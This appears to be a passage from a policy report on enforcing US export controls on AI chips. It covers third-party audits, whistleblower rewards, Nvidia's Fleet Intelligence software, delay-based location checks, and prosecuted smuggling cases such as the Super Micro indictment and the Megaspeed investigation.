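Aarne and Grunewald would have private firms do most of the visits. BIS would accredit these firms as auditors and approve each auditor's plan for checking chips. Anyone importing the chips would have to hire an accredited auditor, either as a condition of a licence or in return for a licence exemption. The auditor would visit the data centre at random times, count the servers, inspect a few closely, and report any evidence of a violation to BIS. BIS could penalise an auditor that did not carry out its plan.

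No such system exists yet. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three BIS staff could set one up in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. Fourteen would be more than the ten extra staff the Congressional Budget Office allowed for the whole Chip Security Act.

They put the cost of the visits at about $2.5 million a year for every million chips. At 840 visits, that is roughly $3,000 each, which seems low for sending someone who can recognise a fake server to a foreign data centre. But even at $30,000 a visit, the cost would be only about $25 a year per chip, or $200 for the $250,000 server in Johor. Small operators would pay more per chip, since a company with a single server would have to pay for a whole visit.

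To check where the chips are, an auditor would need their serial numbers, a map of the racks, the delivery records and access to the building. To check who is using them, it would also need rental contracts, bills and the operator's research into its customers. Neither check would require seeing the customers' data or AI models.

An auditor also needs some evidence that did not come from its client. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) applies the computing rule "garbage in, garbage out" to export audits. It points out that a certificate in which a buyer promises not to divert the goods is only the buyer's word. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving auditors secure access to the shipping details that exporters file with the government. If those filings showed that 120 servers had gone to a site and the operator's inventory listed only 100, the auditor would ask about the missing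 20.

### Lenient auditors

The biggest flaw in the proposal is that the importer would choose and pay the auditor. Aarne and Grunewald want auditors to compete to do the work efficiently while meeting BIS's standards. Competition should bring down the price, but an operator with something to hide would look for the auditor least likely to find it. Penalties for departing from the plan would apply to an auditor that skipped visits, but not to one that made every visit and deliberately checked only the front row of racks. Aarne and Grunewald would also let manufacturers become auditors, so a chip designer could have to report its own customers.

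Pollution control provides good experimental evidence on how to fix this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment there in which the researchers randomly assigned auditors to one group of factories, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings measured again. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution.

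BIS could copy all three changes. It could assign auditors from its approved list and have importers pay a flat fee per chip into a common fund, which would also spare small operators the cost of a whole visit. It might need Congress's permission to collect the fee. BIS inspectors could then repeat one visit in 20 without warning, or about 42 a year for every million chips, which is within their present capacity. If an auditor faked 20 visits, there would be a 64 per cent chance that BIS repeated at least one of them. Chips are easier to move than the factory chimneys inspected in Gujarat, and an operator might bring in borrowed servers between the two visits, so the second inspector would have to come soon after the first and check the same serial numbers.

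### Rewards for insiders

Employees, such as a technician in Johor who helps load servers onto a lorry at night, often know about a diversion before any auditor does. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to work well for verifying AI agreements and note that they have strong precedents. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) proposes one modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme.

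The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create such a programme at BIS. Thomas Kean, a Republican congressman from New Jersey, offered a version as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026. If an informant's information led to a fine of more than $1 million, this version would pay the informant between 10 and 30 per cent of what the government collects. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. People could report anonymously, though they might have to identify themselves to collect a reward. They would not have to be American citizens, so the technician in Johor would qualify.

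For a fine the size of Bosch's $36 million, the reward would be between $3.6 million and $10.8 million. But the reward depends on the money collected, so an informant who exposed a shell company with no money would get nothing. The rewards would therefore work best against server makers and established cloud companies, which can pay fines, and worst against the small resellers that may be doing the smuggling. BIS could still pay an informant who exposed a reseller if the evidence also led to a larger firm that had knowingly supplied it.

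The amendment also limits rewards for people whose job is to find violations. An employee of a firm that audits the operator's compliance would usually have to report internally first and wait 120 days before qualifying. The wait is reasonable when the employer will pass the finding to BIS anyway, but less reasonable when the employer has buried it, because the servers could be in China long before the 120 days are up. The amendment makes exceptions for obstruction of an investigation and for "significant financial harm", but smuggling chips to a military laboratory may not cause financial harm in the ordinary sense. Congress could fix this by letting inspectors from accredited auditors report directly to BIS and still qualify.

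The amendment forbids employers to punish informants, and allows those who lose their jobs to sue in a US court for reinstatement and double back pay. These protections would do little for the technician if the operator were a Malaysian company with no American business.

The bill is not yet law. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, sponsored the Senate version, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, and it was last recorded as being held at the desk, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, according to the site's separate page of the same title. The bill is not among the three measures that Eastland named on 4 December as cleared for the final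 defence bill: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act.

Some informants can already seek rewards from the Justice Department, which runs a pilot programme for corporate whistleblowers that covers export violations, according to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*. A programme at BIS would still be useful because BIS can impose civil penalties even when prosecutors decide not to bring a case.

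### Too many reports and nobody to blame

Dividing the duty could send BIS many duplicate reports. In the earlier example of 100,000 servers abroad, about 1,050 would fail a network check each month. If the designer, server maker, distributor and operator all had to report each failure, BIS would get about 4,200 reports on the same servers. The table avoids this by making one firm responsible for reporting each fact. The other firms would answer questions or correct an entry they knew to be wrong, and the registry would file everything under the server's serial number.

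A harder problem is that each firm may assume somebody else is responsible. When a server disappears between the reseller and the operator, the reseller can say it delivered the server and the operator can say it never arrived. One solution is to keep the seller responsible for an entry until the buyer confirms it. The reseller would then have to account for any server that no buyer had confirmed within, say, 30 days, and the server maker would not have to answer for a sale it had no part in.

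This would sometimes be unfair to an honest reseller whose customer took the server and refused to confirm receipt. The reseller could protect itself by keeping the carrier's proof of delivery and promptly reporting the refusal to BIS, which would want to know about such a customer anyway.

Dividing the duty need not weaken it. BIS could hold each firm fully liable for its own entries, so that an operator could not excuse a false inventory by saying the auditor had missed it. Otherwise, dishonest operators could use a clean audit to escape liability. The auditor would be separately liable for a careless inspection.

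### Confidential data in one place

A complete registry would be valuable to spies, thieves and competitors because it would show where the world's most powerful computers are and who owns them. If it included rental contracts, it would also show which companies were preparing to train large AI models. Avellar and Grunewald note that the government already keeps exporters' shipping filings confidential for commercial and security reasons. Those filings contain much less information than a registry would about what is in a particular building today.

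On the other hand, a registry could protect some secrets better than the November rule does, because operators could send customer information to BIS instead of to their suppliers.

BIS could also collect less data. It needs serial numbers and sites to track hardware, but most rental contracts could stay with the operator, where an auditor could read them. BIS would need to identify the customers in large rentals, because otherwise it cannot add up a customer's chips across several operators. Codes in place of names would work only if every operator used the same code for the same company, and whoever held the key could still identify the customers. BIS would do better to collect names only above a size threshold, store them separately from the list of sites, and keep a record of every official who looks one up.

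## What a chip designer can learn about a chip after it is sold

A registry of exported chips would start from the designer's list of serial numbers. Designers say they could add little to that list after the sale, because they often cannot see where a chip goes. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has made statements that point both ways. Before the Senate on 3 December 2026 he placed smuggling several customers away from his company. Only weeks earlier he had defended its dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, by saying "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of AI chip Nvidia sells.)

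In the transcript published by Hendrix, Senator Elizabeth Warren called that a lie "unless he counted with his eyes closed", because some of the chips had reportedly turned up in Shanghai. Huang maintains that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

Nvidia can count chips in person only if someone lets it into the building. It has ways to learn about a chip remotely, but most of them also depend on the operator's cooperation.

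### A secret key in every chip

A modern AI chip contains a secret key that no other chip has. The chip can use it to prove its identity over a network, a process called cryptographic attestation. In outline, it works like this:

1. A server sends the chip a number that it has just picked at random.
2. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number.
3. The server checks the signature against a public certificate for that chip.

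Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass off a recorded reply as a new one. A valid signature shows that a particular chip is switched on and can be reached, but not where it is, since the chip would produce the same signature in Shenzhen as in Johor.

Nvidia's version also checks the chip's firmware and settings. The chip signs measurements of them, and an Nvidia service compares these with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, as Nvidia explained when it launched its Fleet Intelligence software in May 2026. A failure could mean tampering or just outdated firmware.

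Inspectors can also use attestation. Anyone can print a serial number on a sticker, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors read the stickers first and then use attestation to verify the identity of a switched-on chip.

James Petrie, an expert at the Future of Life Institute on the security of AI computing hardware, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows that its processors already contain the key needed for location tracking. This key is the main reason designers would not need new hardware to locate their chips.

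### Updates, repairs and visits

A designer also has some contact with its chips through the firmware updates it writes, but the operator decides whether to install them. An operator can download an update once and copy it to every machine in a data center, so the designer learns very little from the download about how many chips are there or which ones they are.

Updates matter mainly because they can add functions to a chip, such as answering location checks. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the designer do this by storing the chip's key securely, opening a narrow channel for signed replies and adding software to handle them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has estimated that this could take as little as six months, according to Transformer. A major change to a chip's architecture typically takes two to three years.

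Designers learn little from repairs because the chips rarely need replacing. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year. At that rate, the eight chips in the Johor server would need one replacement about every 28 years. A smuggler with 1,000 chips would have four or five failures a year, and could buy spares on the grey market instead of making a warranty claim. The Johor operator would also probably call the server maker before Nvidia. A designer could wait a long time for a claim from the wrong country, though one would be a strong clue that chips had been smuggled.

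Contracts can give a designer much more information. Nvidia requires some partner clouds to deliver telemetry, a stream of readings about the machines' condition, within 120 seconds. They must also report incidents and maintenance to Nvidia. These terms show that a designer can get nearly live data from a customer that agrees to supply it, although Nvidia did not write them to catch smugglers.

Nvidia says it will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, though an inspection can confirm only that the chips were there that day. Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a customer that fails or refuses an inspection, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

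### Timing the reply

Delay-based location verification times the exchange of signals described above. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes.

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the whole exchange takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip's distance $d$ from the server, in kilometres, can be no more than

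$$d \leq \frac{200 \times t}{2} = 100t$$

A reply within 3 milliseconds means the chip is within about 300 kilometres of the server it is replying to. The chip must sign the reply, because otherwise any nearby computer could answer in its place.

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore, across the strait from Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the chip replies in 3 milliseconds, it is not in Shenzhen or anywhere else in China.

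A slow reply is much less informative. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, which includes both Shenzhen and Johor. Somebody may have smuggled the server, or it may still be in its rack in Johor and a busy network or roundabout cable route delayed the signal. A slow reply is therefore only a reason to try again or ask questions, whereas a fast one is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light.

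The chip also needs time to sign. If signing took 5 milliseconds, even a chip beside the server would take slightly longer than that to reply, and the formula would only show that it was within a little over 500 kilometres. The designer could correct for this by subtracting the shortest time that chip model needs to sign.

Geography also limits the method. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a circle of 300 kilometres around a landmark server there would include part of southern China. Ruling out China would require a reply from the chip in under about 1.4 milliseconds, or a measurement from another landmark server further south. If a chip had no landmark server within 2,000 kilometres, the method could never put a tight limit on its location, even if its owner were honest.

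Satellite positioning signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer, and are easy to fake. Delay-based checks have the further advantage of revealing only a chip's rough location.

### The H100 prototype and the bill

Researchers have tried the method on Nvidia's H100. They used servers from Google's commercial cloud as landmarks, which suggests that a designer could rent much of the network instead of building it. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". The prototype is good evidence that a chip already on sale can give a signed, timed reply, but it gives little indication of how often the check would fail across a million chips in ordinary data centres.

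Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop. It estimates that a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers, at roughly $25,000 each, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

For a million chips, the network of landmark servers would cost between $2.50 and $12.50 per chip each year. The low end is about the same as the estimate for physical audits. But the total cost of audits rises with the number of chips, while one landmark server can check a great many, so with five million chips the network would cost at most $2.50 per chip each year.

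Neither figure includes the cost of the people who would investigate failed checks, and nobody has tested the estimates by building the full network. But the estimates would have to be far too low for cost to become a good objection. According to Eastland, Nvidia made $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026. The high estimate for a year of landmark servers is about 0.5 per cent of that.

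A more serious problem is that determined operators can evade location checks. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing more landmark servers near high-risk countries, keeping a registry of where each chip should be, and sending inspectors when something looks odd.

### From "no tracking" to compulsory software

Nvidia's public position has changed a lot since 2025. That summer, it belonged to the industry group that called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported that in August Nvidia responded to suggestions that exported chips should have remote off-switches by saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A delay-based location check can work without a kill switch or a backdoor.

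According to TechInformed, Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate which country a chip was in, and had shown it privately to customers. An Nvidia spokesperson said the software would monitor "fleet health, integrity, and inventory" but did not confirm that it could locate a chip, Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*.

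In its announcement that month, Nvidia described an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for keeping data centres running smoothly and said its chips had no "hardware tracking technology". This is true if the phrase means a part that broadcasts its position. But it is easy to misread as saying that the hardware has no role in locating a chip, when a software location check would need the secret key in the hardware to be trustworthy.

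The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. In November, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that Nvidia required cloud companies in South-East Asia to enrol before they could become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips.

On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require all "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use the software. The software would let them "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to the announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

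After Huang's Senate hearing three days later, Nvidia promoted Fleet Intelligence as a "new piece of technology", according to Eastland. But customers had been able to install it since May, and only the requirement was new. *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) reports that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start or how it would check locations during an audit.

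### What Fleet Intelligence records

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. Nvidia's (2026) list of what the agent monitored as of April includes the chips' power use, temperature, workload, memory and errors, and details of the server's processors, disks, network and software, but not location.

With the default settings in Nvidia's *Configuration* guide, the agent sends health data every minute, an inventory every hour and an attestation every day. An older edition of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* gives a default storage period of 365 days. These data provide a far fuller record of an enrolled server than the two reports a year that BIS used to get from approved data centres.

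The location data is harder to assess. Operators can group their servers into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. But according to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the zone's name comes from the agent that the operator sets up, and a server without a zone name appears as "Unassigned". The name is therefore the operator's own claim about location, much like a written attestation.

The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* show that later versions also have location fields for each server and zone. These fields are real evidence only if Nvidia fills them in from timed replies, rather than repeating what the operator entered. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software would estimate location from reply times to Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as ordinary internet geolocation. That may be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but probably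 not whether it is in Johor or Singapore.

Before BIS relies on the tool in an audit, it should find out which kind of location it is being shown.

### Who can see the data

Nvidia's launch announcement says that the software's agent streams its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, and that Nvidia will gather "anonymous signals" about faults from all users. This does not fit TechCrunch's report that the software sends no data directly to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware makes a narrower claim, that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

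The readings are probably stored on Nvidia's computers, in an account that the customer controls. The customer can share them with other organisations, which Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* guide presents as a way to get help from a cloud provider. An operator could perhaps give BIS access in the same way.

As worded, the November requirement has customers use the tool to verify their own chips for BIS. It does not commit Nvidia to watching for missing chips between audits or reporting them. A server could disappear in January, and nobody outside the operator would need to notice until a BIS audit in June.

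Holding the data might still change Nvidia's legal position. A designer that has never collected location data can say that it is not self-blinding. That defence is weaker for a company that runs the service that stores its customers' data, even if its staff choose not to look at it. It is unclear how much weaker, because the BIS guidance does not cover data a company holds for a customer.

### Whether the operator can switch it off

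The operator could switch the software off, according to instructions Nvidia published before the November announcement. A single command in Nvidia's *Usage* guide removes a server's credentials, and the server then sends nothing more until somebody enrols it again. The operator can also turn off attestation alone, or leave the machine's details out of what the agent sends. For sites with no network connection, the software has a mode that saves readings to files.

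The chips keep working whether or not the operator stays enrolled. Nvidia designed the agent to read data without changing anything on the machine, and the company has ruled out the kind of remote off-switch that could force an operator to remain in the program.

Nvidia could still make enrolment a condition of supply and treat a server that stops reporting as a breach. This could give a neocloud that wants next year's chips a strong incentive to stay enrolled. Because operators could disconnect their servers, the condition would work only if Nvidia looked for gaps in reporting and acted on them. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for leaving.

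### Chips that never enrol

A smuggled server may never connect to Nvidia. If a reseller in Kuala Lumpur sent it straight to Shenzhen, it could not respond to a signal in transit, and the operator there would have no reason to install Nvidia's software agent.

The designer could notice that a chip had never been enrolled, but this is useful only if nearly all honest customers enrol. Suppose a designer has sold a million chips abroad, and smugglers have taken 50,000 of them and enrolled none. If 100,000 chips are enrolled, about one in 18 of the unenrolled chips has been smuggled. If 900,000 are enrolled, half of the unenrolled chips have been smuggled, and the designer could give BIS a list worth investigating.

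Nvidia seems to be much closer to the first case. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips. At the price of the chips in the Johor server, these would be worth a little over $3 billion. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025 alone, according to a Financial Times story that CNA republished as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The comparison is rough, since the revenue includes some sales to Taiwan and China and may include other products. Still, it suggests that only a small share of the chips Nvidia has sold abroad are enrolled.

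The November requirement should raise that share, but it applies only to neoclouds. Unless Nvidia defines the term broadly, the requirement would not cover a university, a manufacturer or a shell company that doesn't call itself a neocloud.

### Older chips

Nvidia's launch announcement for Fleet Intelligence says that attestation works on the company's two latest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. An operator can still enrol a Hopper server, but Nvidia then has to rely on what the server's software reports about its chips, without a signed proof from each one.

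This looks like a limit of the product rather than the chip, because the prototype location check ran on an H100. Nvidia could presumably extend attestation to Hopper. The gap matters because many of the controlled chips already abroad are Hopper models, and the H200, the model that BIS has considered licensing for sale to China, is also a Hopper chip.

### Chips sold through resellers

Resale also limits what a designer can learn. Nvidia can set terms for companies that buy from it directly or want its partner status, but a firm that bought one server from a reseller may have no agreement with Nvidia and may never have heard of Fleet Intelligence. In the Gigabyte case, Nvidia might have known about the server maker's order but not about its Malaysian customer.

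But designers still have some influence over these sales. In November 2026, Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow them to ship their orders, according to the Financial Times. Server makers evidently know which country an order is going to, and Nvidia can get them to act on that information. Nvidia also keeps a list of approved buyers and has reportedly removed half of the Asian companies from it.

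Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips so that his government can help prevent unauthorised re-exports, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. He presumably thinks Nvidia knows who the buyers are. A designer could require server makers and distributors to report each buyer's name along with the serial numbers. It would rely on those firms' records, and a shell company could still give a false name, but the designer would learn more than it could from a list of chips sold to a server maker such as Gigabyte.

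### Who is using the chip

None of these methods reveals who is renting a chip. If the Johor operator replaced its start-up customer with a Chinese company, the eight chips would give the same signatures in the same number of milliseconds. Fleet Intelligence might show that the chips had become busier, but that could just as easily happen if the start-up's business grew.

Nvidia has tried to control how its chips are used through its terms of business. It has reportedly told cloud companies to provide at least 51 per cent of their computing services to customers outside China. Nvidia would need the companies' contracts and bills to check that figure, because data from the chips does not include customers' nationality.

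### Which parts of the claim hold

Nvidia can still check on the chips in the Johor server after sale, as long as the server is online and its operator cooperates. It can confirm the identity of a recent chip every day, and could verify at little cost that the chip is within a few hundred kilometres of a landmark server. If Nvidia lacks this information about a customer it supplies directly, that is mainly because it has not required the customer to provide it.

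Nvidia may not know the final buyer of a resold chip, but it could require more of the companies in between, as its November shipping halt showed.

The claim is right for a chip in transit, or one whose owner stops it from sending data. A designer can see honest customers' chips far more clearly than smugglers' chips, so its data would help BIS mainly by elimination, and only once most honest operators have enrolled. The claim is also right about who rents a chip, and no amount of enrolment or better timing would change that.

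## Who held the warning signs in known smuggling cases

By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments reported in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. From the details that governments have published, we can ask which firm could have raised the alarm and when, though most of those details are still allegations.

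### Super Micro: replicas in a warehouse

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro, the Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a company in South-East Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers in its own name for buyers in China. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China.

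Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. That would be 10,000 machines at the $250,000 price of the Johor server, although an FBI official quoted in the release mentions only "hundreds". About $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, roughly seven times the scheme's average pace. The Biden administration's global licensing rule was due to take effect in mid-May. In January 2025, Liaw allegedly urged a Company-1 executive to "speed these up before May 13", according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*.

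At the time, nobody needed a licence to ship these chips to most of South-East Asia. On paper, then, the shipments were authorized until Company-1 sent the servers on, before any data centre had installed them. Super Micro may have held no licence or other authorization for these sales, so the reporting duty in the 2025 drafts of the Chip Security Act might not have covered them, even though this was the biggest chip-smuggling case that US prosecutors had brought. The 2026 drafts avoid this problem by attaching the check to the chip's export.

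Super Micro's compliance staff were best placed to see the warning signs. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says they put holds on shipments as Company-1's orders grew, and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases.

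Those leases would have been worth checking. An eight-chip server of this kind draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them need about 100 megawatts before cooling. A landlord or power company could have said whether Company-1 had close to that much power.

Super Micro says the men deceived it, and prosecutors have not charged the company. If the allegations are true, the people who noticed the problem worked for people who profited from it. A duty to report only confirmed diversion would have left Liaw free to stop the inquiry before anyone confirmed the diversion. A rule requiring the company to notify BIS whenever it placed a hold over suspected diversion would have been harder for him to get around.

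For an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. They reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

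They recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet, look for tampered stickers and make sure the equipment works. If half the servers in a warehouse were replicas, an inspector who switched on five at random would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. A replica also has no secret key, so it could not sign a reply.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not establish the guilt of Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang is a fugitive. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator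 pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, the intermediary was reportedly Thai and the servers reportedly went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them. The Justice Department credits an FBI investigation but does not say what prompted it.

Nvidia supplied the chips in the servers, and the prosecutors do not accuse it of anything in their account. Nvidia called enforcement "rigorous and effective" and said it provides no service or support for diverted systems (CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*), but the lack of support evidently did not deter these buyers.

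### Megaspeed: boxes that BIS had already seen

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is suspected of diverting some of its Nvidia hardware to China, but nobody has proved this and the company denies it. Megaspeed split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, then acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia hardware for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, which appear to serve customers in China remotely. These details come from Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation. Renting chips to Chinese customers was generally legal before the November 2026 rule, so having Chinese customers was not in itself evidence of a crime.

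BIS saw an early warning sign itself. In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes. American officials worried that somebody would ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected, without conclusive evidence, that some chips had already reached China. They passed their concerns to Nvidia and to the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities, according to Tayyar.

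Singapore gives a different account. Its police began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over possible false declarations. But Singapore learned of American interest in the company only on 24 June 2025, when BIS inspected Megaspeed with the company's consent, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). If that is right, both governments investigated Megaspeed for months before Singapore knew that the United States was doing so.

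US investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list in June. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, still received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight more months, from third parties or from Nvidia itself. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission. If so, one part of the department was allowing shipments to a group that another part was investigating, and another report from Nvidia would not have resolved that conflict.

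Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion (UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*). Malaysia's trade ministry says that Speedmatrix rents space in Malaysian data centres and has never had a permit to re-export AI chips. The ministry says it is still working with customs to find out whether any chips left the country (Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*). The data centre owners' records of equipment leaving their buildings could help establish this.

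Server makers' records could help too. Singapore's ministry says that other companies under investigation bought the servers, which then went through Singapore to Malaysia. It complains of "limited cooperation" from Super Micro, which replies that it has engaged with every request and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*. Both could be right about who bought the servers, because a company that bought through somebody else would not be on the server maker's customer list.

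In February 2026 Singapore police concluded they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. They are still investigating the company and six other people. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), and the Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation.

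Twenty-six months passed between the visit to the boxes and the blacklisting. During that time, BIS had suspicions but lacked proof. If its official had listed the serial numbers on the boxes and come back two months later, BIS would have known by the end of 2024 whether those servers were still there, and the answer might have cleared Megaspeed.

### Thailand and Malaysia: a Florida front company

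In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand from September 2023. The US Department of Justice alleges that they bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that two of them owned. According to Fortune's (2025) description of the indictment, they found customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and another American company. According to The Edge Singapore, two shipments took 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and law enforcement disrupted two more. Investigators had evidently found the scheme before the third shipment was complete, but the 400 chips had already been sent.

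The buyer itself diverted the chips, so no honest exporter or operator stood between the seller and the smugglers. The seller was therefore the firm best placed to object. A company with an estate agent's name ordering data centre chips resembles BIS's own example of a warning sign, a bakery ordering lasers.

The case is a poor example of the need for location verification, although John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said it showed that need. Researchers built their prototype location check on the H100, which is newer than the A100, so a check might not run on the A100. Janford also bought its chips as an American company, and the June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to cover chips inside the United States. If the duty to verify location applied only after an export was declared, a smuggler could avoid it by not declaring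 the export.

Alan Hao Hsu of Texas pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, which prosecutors say he bought from a supplier in North Carolina. His company had virtually no assets, and more than $50 million in wire transfers tied to China funded the scheme, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The shipping papers described the goods as adapters and computer servers. The supplier could have asked how such a company could afford the order, and the transfers were a warning sign for the banks that handled them. In another case, prosecutors accuse three people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company to ship through Thailand (US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*).

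### Singapore: the signed form

Singapore's fraud case began with an anonymous tip-off. Police raided several premises in February 2025 and charged three men the next day. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said American suppliers had sent servers to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He did not know whether they had gone further. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said. Prosecutors said the transactions totalled US$390 million (The Edge Malaysia, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions*, 2025).

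The main defendants are the chief executive, finance chief and head of sales of the Aperia Group. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). The controller of a separate company allegedly told Super Micro that his firm would hold its servers and lease them out. The server makers received the Aperia claims on a certification form, according to CNA's *Tech firm CEO charged with laundering S$38 million in bungalow purchase*.

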